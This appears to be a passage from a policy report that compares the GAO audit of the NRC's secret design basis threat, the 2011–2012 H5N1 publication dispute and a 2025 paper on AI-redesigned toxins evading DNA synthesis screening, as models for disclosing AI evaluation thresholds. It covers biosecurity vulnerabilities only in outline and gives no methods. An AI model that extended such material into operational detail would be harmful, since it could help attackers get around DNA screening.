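GAO's auditors had already seen much of the material that was kept from the court. For their 2006 review, they compared the previous threat with a draft from January 2003, the staff's recommendations that April and the final secret version. They read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part. The NRC had redacted other agencies' classified text from some documents, but when the auditors asked for selected passages, all but one of those agencies agreed to release them.

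The auditors wanted to know whether the threat reflected intelligence about terrorists or what the industry was willing to defend against. They traced each change through two stages.

| Element | What the staff recommended | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | An increase, but only to the size the industry proposed | Accepted it |
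| Weapons | A longer list, without several weapons the industry had opposed | Removed two more |
| Weight of equipment | A limit that allowed for the attackers' need to move quickly | Lowered it |
| Inside help | An insider who might take part in the attack, despite the industry's objections | Kept it, but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening staff |

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined", but found weaknesses. The same staff analysed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments at the same time. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to some weapons partly because of cost. It estimated that defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. NRC officials said they changed the draft after further analysis of the intelligence. GAO wrote that the intelligence had not changed, and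 that the process created the appearance of industry influence.

The commissioners had also removed two weapons without agreeing on criteria for what private guards could reasonably face. The intelligence case for including these weapons was strong, and the memorandum recording the decision contained no reason for it. In their individual comments, the commissioners emphasised different considerations, such as cost or practicality.

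GAO did not find that the industry had dictated the result. The staff and the commissioners rejected some of the industry's objections, and GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for guards. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she told Congress that the review detailed "inappropriate influence".

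The NRC denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It had consulted the industry during the analysis to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to finishing its proposals before seeking comments. It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that the voting record explained their decisions well enough. GAO replied that it wanted only general criteria, and that the voting record didn't show a reason the commissioners agreed on.

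GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had other staff do the first evaluation of the industry's comments, and continued to improve its mock attacks. The evidence that it adopted criteria is weaker. GAO cites the 2007 rule, which clarifies that plants need not resist attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. But in the same rule, the NRC rejected detailed criteria for what private guards can reasonably face, and didn't specify how the commissioners should weigh the relevant factors.

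### What the public could learn from the review

GAO wrote a classified report and a public version that it describes as substantially the same, except for details about the threat and plant security. The public version doesn't name the disputed weapons or give the number of attackers. Readers can still see which elements became stricter, which ones the staff weakened after the industry objected, and where the commissioners overruled the staff.

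GAO disclosed the direction of each change and the arguments about it, which tells readers more than an assurance that the secret number is reasonable. They can decide for themselves whether the industry had too much influence. An AI evaluator could likewise report that a developer had raised its threshold score after a model came close to it, without publishing the score or the test.

By November 2005 the NRC had completed the new mock attacks at only 20 of 65 sites, so GAO thought it too early to conclude that every site could defend against the threat. GAO considered the defence at one site questionable at best. The operator said it then spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and the NRC judged the defence adequate in a second inspection. GAO didn't name the site, so readers could see that the inspections led to changes without learning which plant had been weak.

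### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC decides what attack a plant must be able to repel, approves the plant's security plans and can order it to improve its defences. An AI company's threshold is usually a rule that the company wrote for itself, so the public has more reason to ask for any part it withholds.

GAO works for Congress, not for the NRC or the plants, and its staff could read secret documents. No auditor of AI companies has quite the same independence and access, since even METR reads Anthropic's unredacted reports on terms that Anthropic sets. To copy the nuclear model, governments would first need to give independent auditors a right to read the secret documents. Without that right, a threshold could be kept secret, apart from a short public summary, and no independent auditor would be entitled to check it.

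The NRC also rarely revises the attack that plants must be able to repel. By 2006 it had done so only twice in almost thirty years, so an audit of one version could stay useful for a long time. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its upper weapons threshold three months after introducing it. GAO's review took more than a year, and an AI audit that long might describe a threshold and a model that the company had already replaced.

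Nuclear plants don't move, and it takes months to strengthen their walls and hire guards, so a published limit could remain useful to attackers for years. An AI developer can sometimes change a model's filters in days, which would soon make a published limit out of date. But once someone steals the model's weights or the developer releases them, the developer can't change the filters on copies it no longer controls.

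## Two biology papers and the attempt to publish findings without methods

The NRC can keep secret the number of attackers that plants must be prepared for, because few people outside the plants need it. Scientists have to check and build on each other's results, so withholding part of a scientific paper causes more trouble. In 2011 American officials asked two journals to publish what a pair of experiments had found, but not how to repeat them. The plan failed within four months. A 2025 paper about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders was published with similar restrictions, which are still in place.

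### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them, but it kills many of those who catch it. By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Before 2011, scientists didn't know whether the virus could ever spread easily among people.

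Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with US government funding, each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to model human flu. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, to review both manuscripts. The board could advise but had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

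The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board also wanted the papers to say more about the research's purpose, benefits and safety precautions.

Its members explained their unanimous advice in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that governments needed to know the virus could adapt to mammals in order to prepare, but that the details might help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

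| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier reports the result at a conference in Malta |
| December 20, 2011 | NIH announces the board's advice to remove details |
| January 20, 2012 | Flu researchers pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, later extended |
| February 16–17, 2012 | A WHO meeting supports full publication |
| March 29–30, 2012 | The board reverses its advice |
| April 2012 | The US government accepts the new advice |
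| May 2, 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper online |
| June 22, 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

### Why the board changed its mind

Both researchers revised their manuscripts after the WHO meeting, and the board read the new versions in March. It also questioned the researchers, saw unpublished data on the virus in nature and received a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all the members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once some scientific points had been clarified further.

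The majority thought that neither paper would allow misuse in the near term, because the modified viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and cooperate less.

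To the six dissenters, the modified virus in Fouchier's paper seemed as dangerous as the natural one, so they thought the paper would immediately help someone misuse it. They doubted that health officials could use the data soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

The majority still supported withholding some methods. They said that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a highly lethal airborne virus. They set this new limit after deciding that the revised paper fell within it.

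It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from new facts and how much from the difficulty of redacting the papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed the board had come to understand the public health value better. In *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check (Update)* (2012), Fouchier described the WHO meeting's view as a consensus. But CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that Paul Keim, the board's chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, attended and did not yet support full publication. Some of the evidence the board saw in March was secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified the change.

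The clarifications mattered because people who had heard only the headline finding, including any would-be attackers, would have had an exaggerated idea of the danger. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The Congressional Research Service gives a much milder account of the results, in which the new strain spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused less severe disease.

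### Nobody could deliver the withheld part

The December plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and officials with a legitimate need for them. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to do this. By the end of March the government still didn't have one, so the journals could give the details either to everyone or to almost nobody. The board urged the government to hurry.

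Such a system would have needed a long list of recipients. The virus had infected people in at least 15 countries, and laboratories and health officials around the world were among those watching it for changes. If each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking the details in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 20 recipients and about 92% with 500.

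The law also had no obvious place for a partly secret paper. US policy was to leave basic research open or, in rare cases, classify it. Export rules exempt basic research, but according to an older Congressional Research Service report, research loses this exemption if someone reviews the results for sensitive information before publication. A review meant to make a paper safe could therefore make it harder to share with foreign scientists. Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the Dutch government held its own review of Fouchier's work. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export that needed a licence, which it granted in April.

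An American list of approved readers would also have caused resentment, because a country that had supplied virus samples might have needed the US government's permission to read the results. Both groups had received samples through a WHO network, and WHO's members had recently agreed that countries that supply samples should share in the benefits.

The board also started late. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes Fouchier's talk in Malta, three months before the board's advice became public. A talk contains less than a manuscript, but the audience already knew that the experiment had worked. Journal editors and reviewers had already received the manuscripts. The board later said that researchers and funders should deal with such questions early in a project, not when a paper is ready to publish.

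### Whether the finding was itself the hazard

The board's first recommendation was based on the assumption that most of the danger was in the details. But every capable laboratory could learn from the finding alone that the virus could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain until then. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The board itself wrote that both groups had used well-known techniques, so a skilled team could have concluded from a redacted paper that the work was worth trying, and tried it. Redaction would have done more to slow readers who could follow a method but not devise one, though even they would have needed considerable skill.

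Other critics objected to the experiments themselves, because a modified virus might escape from a laboratory. Removing the methods from a paper does not reduce that risk, and publishing the finding might encourage more laboratories to do similar work. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that people also disagreed about what the experiments had shown.

Defenders wanted some of the same details that worried the board. Some experts hoped to check wild viruses for the particular genetic changes as an early warning. Kawaoka thought it more important to watch for the traits those changes produce. If he was right, health officials could have managed with less of the detail the board wanted withheld, which makes its original advice look better than its critics allowed.

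### The DNA screening paper

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, mostly by comparing them with known ones. In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that free AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software often missed it. Two large DNA manufacturers confirmed the problem.

The researchers treated it like a newly discovered software flaw. They told a small group, including US government officials, and worked with screening companies on software patches. They then repeated the tests on 72 toxins and viral proteins. In a Microsoft Research podcast, they say they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members, around July 2024. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, followed that December. *Science* published the final paper, *Strengthening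 nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on October 2, 2025.

The published paper gives the finding, the reasons for concern, an outline of the tests and the overall results before and after the updates. The researchers put the rest into three restricted groups: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the computer code. For each item, they asked how much more it would help someone who wanted to do harm than the free tools alone would. This is essentially the uplift calculation, and it led them to publish some material they might otherwise have withheld.

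### Who decides on access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the material can become public when the risk falls, that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed, and that an endowment pays for the scheme.

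Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it. People without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and let them reply. This process is better than a vague promise of access for "legitimate" researchers, because rejected applicants can see what to dispute.

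But IBBIS isn't independent of the paper, because it employs Alexanian, a coauthor. Microsoft Research's *Paraphrase Project* lists other contributors from companies that make DNA or screen DNA orders. A sceptic would have to ask IBBIS for the evidence, and the non-disclosure terms might prevent someone who found a mistake from publishing the proof.

Little is known about how the scheme has worked. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's bio programme interviewed a small international organisation, unnamed but closely matching IBBIS. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every user, and possibly to pay lawyers to handle user agreements and export controls. It was still working out the terms of the agreements, so the interview may have been before the scheme opened. Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft seems to have published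 the number of requests, approvals or refusals. IBBIS could publish these numbers every year without helping anyone evade screening.

### The two cases part by part

Operational detail in these papers corresponds to the task specifics of a threshold.

| Part | Bird flu, as the board advised in 2011 | Bird flu, as published in 2012 | DNA screening, as published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Public | Public | Public |
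| Rationale | Public, with more about benefits and safety | Public | Public, with reasons for withholding data |
| Study design | Removed where it would help someone repeat the work | Public | Public in outline, and fuller than in the preprint |
| Operational detail | Removed, with access promised to those who needed it | Public, after revision | Sequences, individual screening results and code available only on application |

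Readers of a redacted bird flu paper could hardly have checked its conclusions. Eighteen board members read Fouchier's full manuscript and still disagreed about whether the virus remained highly lethal. Anyone with less information would have had to trust the journal and the board.

The DNA paper is easier to assess. Readers can see that the researchers tested the redesigned toxins only on computers, so the paper doesn't prove that the toxins would be poisonous. Readers can't check from the paper alone whether the software missed a particular sequence, but a specialist with the free design tools and access to screening software could run a similar test without IBBIS's permission. A skilled attacker could do much of this too, so the restrictions protect less when outsiders can more easily repeat the study.

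The peer reviewers at *Science* weren't satisfied with the first manuscript and asked for some of the sensitive details. The researchers designed the access scheme in response, and the final paper contains much more information than the preprint. But according to Alexanian, biologists who had read many vague warnings about AI found even the preprint more convincing than those warnings because it had data.

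The DNA researchers also had several practical advantages over the bird flu board. The people who most needed to act were a few dozen companies already in a consortium, and they could protect themselves by installing an update, which didn't require making the sequences public. The researchers kept the details confidential while the companies did this and arranged for someone to hold the restricted data before the paper came out. The bird flu board had to find people to receive the restricted details afterwards, and no update could protect them against a virus.

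Making these arrangements was slow. Wittmann said that screening companies fixed the first problem within a week or two, but deciding what to publish took from a year and a half to nearly two years. An AI developer would therefore need to choose the recipients and agree on the terms before a test gives an alarming result.

### Whether withholding protected anyone

The bird flu case gives critics of withholding plenty of evidence. The journals eventually published both papers with their methods, and there is no public record of anyone using those methods in an attack. The dispute also made the work famous. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) contrasts the "worldwide firestorm" over H5N1 with a 2005 case in which the board quickly supported publishing the synthesis of the 1918 pandemic virus, with little public debate. However, Fouchier's dramatic remarks probably contributed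 to the attention.

The lack of an attack is weak evidence that publication was safe. If the papers had created a 1% chance of misuse each year, there would still have been about an 87% chance of no misuse in the fourteen years since. A 1% yearly chance would be far too high for an event that could kill millions.

The restrictions on the DNA data may also protect very little, because anyone can still use the tools that produced it. NTI's *Risky Business* finds almost no safeguards on openly available protein design tools. In June, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) described most screening as voluntary and uneven. An attacker could therefore look for a company that doesn't check orders carefully, and would then have less use for a list of sequences that evade the better software.

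The best evidence that withholding gave the companies time to respond comes from the months before the DNA researchers published anything. If they had announced the weakness in late 2023, attackers could have tried to exploit it while the companies were still updating their software. By the time the preprint appeared, the companies had updates available and the consortium's members knew about them. This argument holds only if nobody hostile had found the weakness independently, which is plausible but impossible to confirm.

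The bird flu delay also gave people time, but mostly for discussion. The researchers clarified their results, WHO held its meeting, and the US government issued a policy on overseeing research that could be misused. None of this made people less vulnerable to the virus. Two years later, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, reported in his retrospective *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

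Delaying the DNA paper is therefore much easier to justify than restricting its data indefinitely. The delay gave companies time to install a fix. The continuing restrictions might give defenders a little more time, but they make the paper harder to check. The restrictions are most useful while many DNA companies still run old software or none, so IBBIS could reasonably release each group of data once enough companies have installed the updates.
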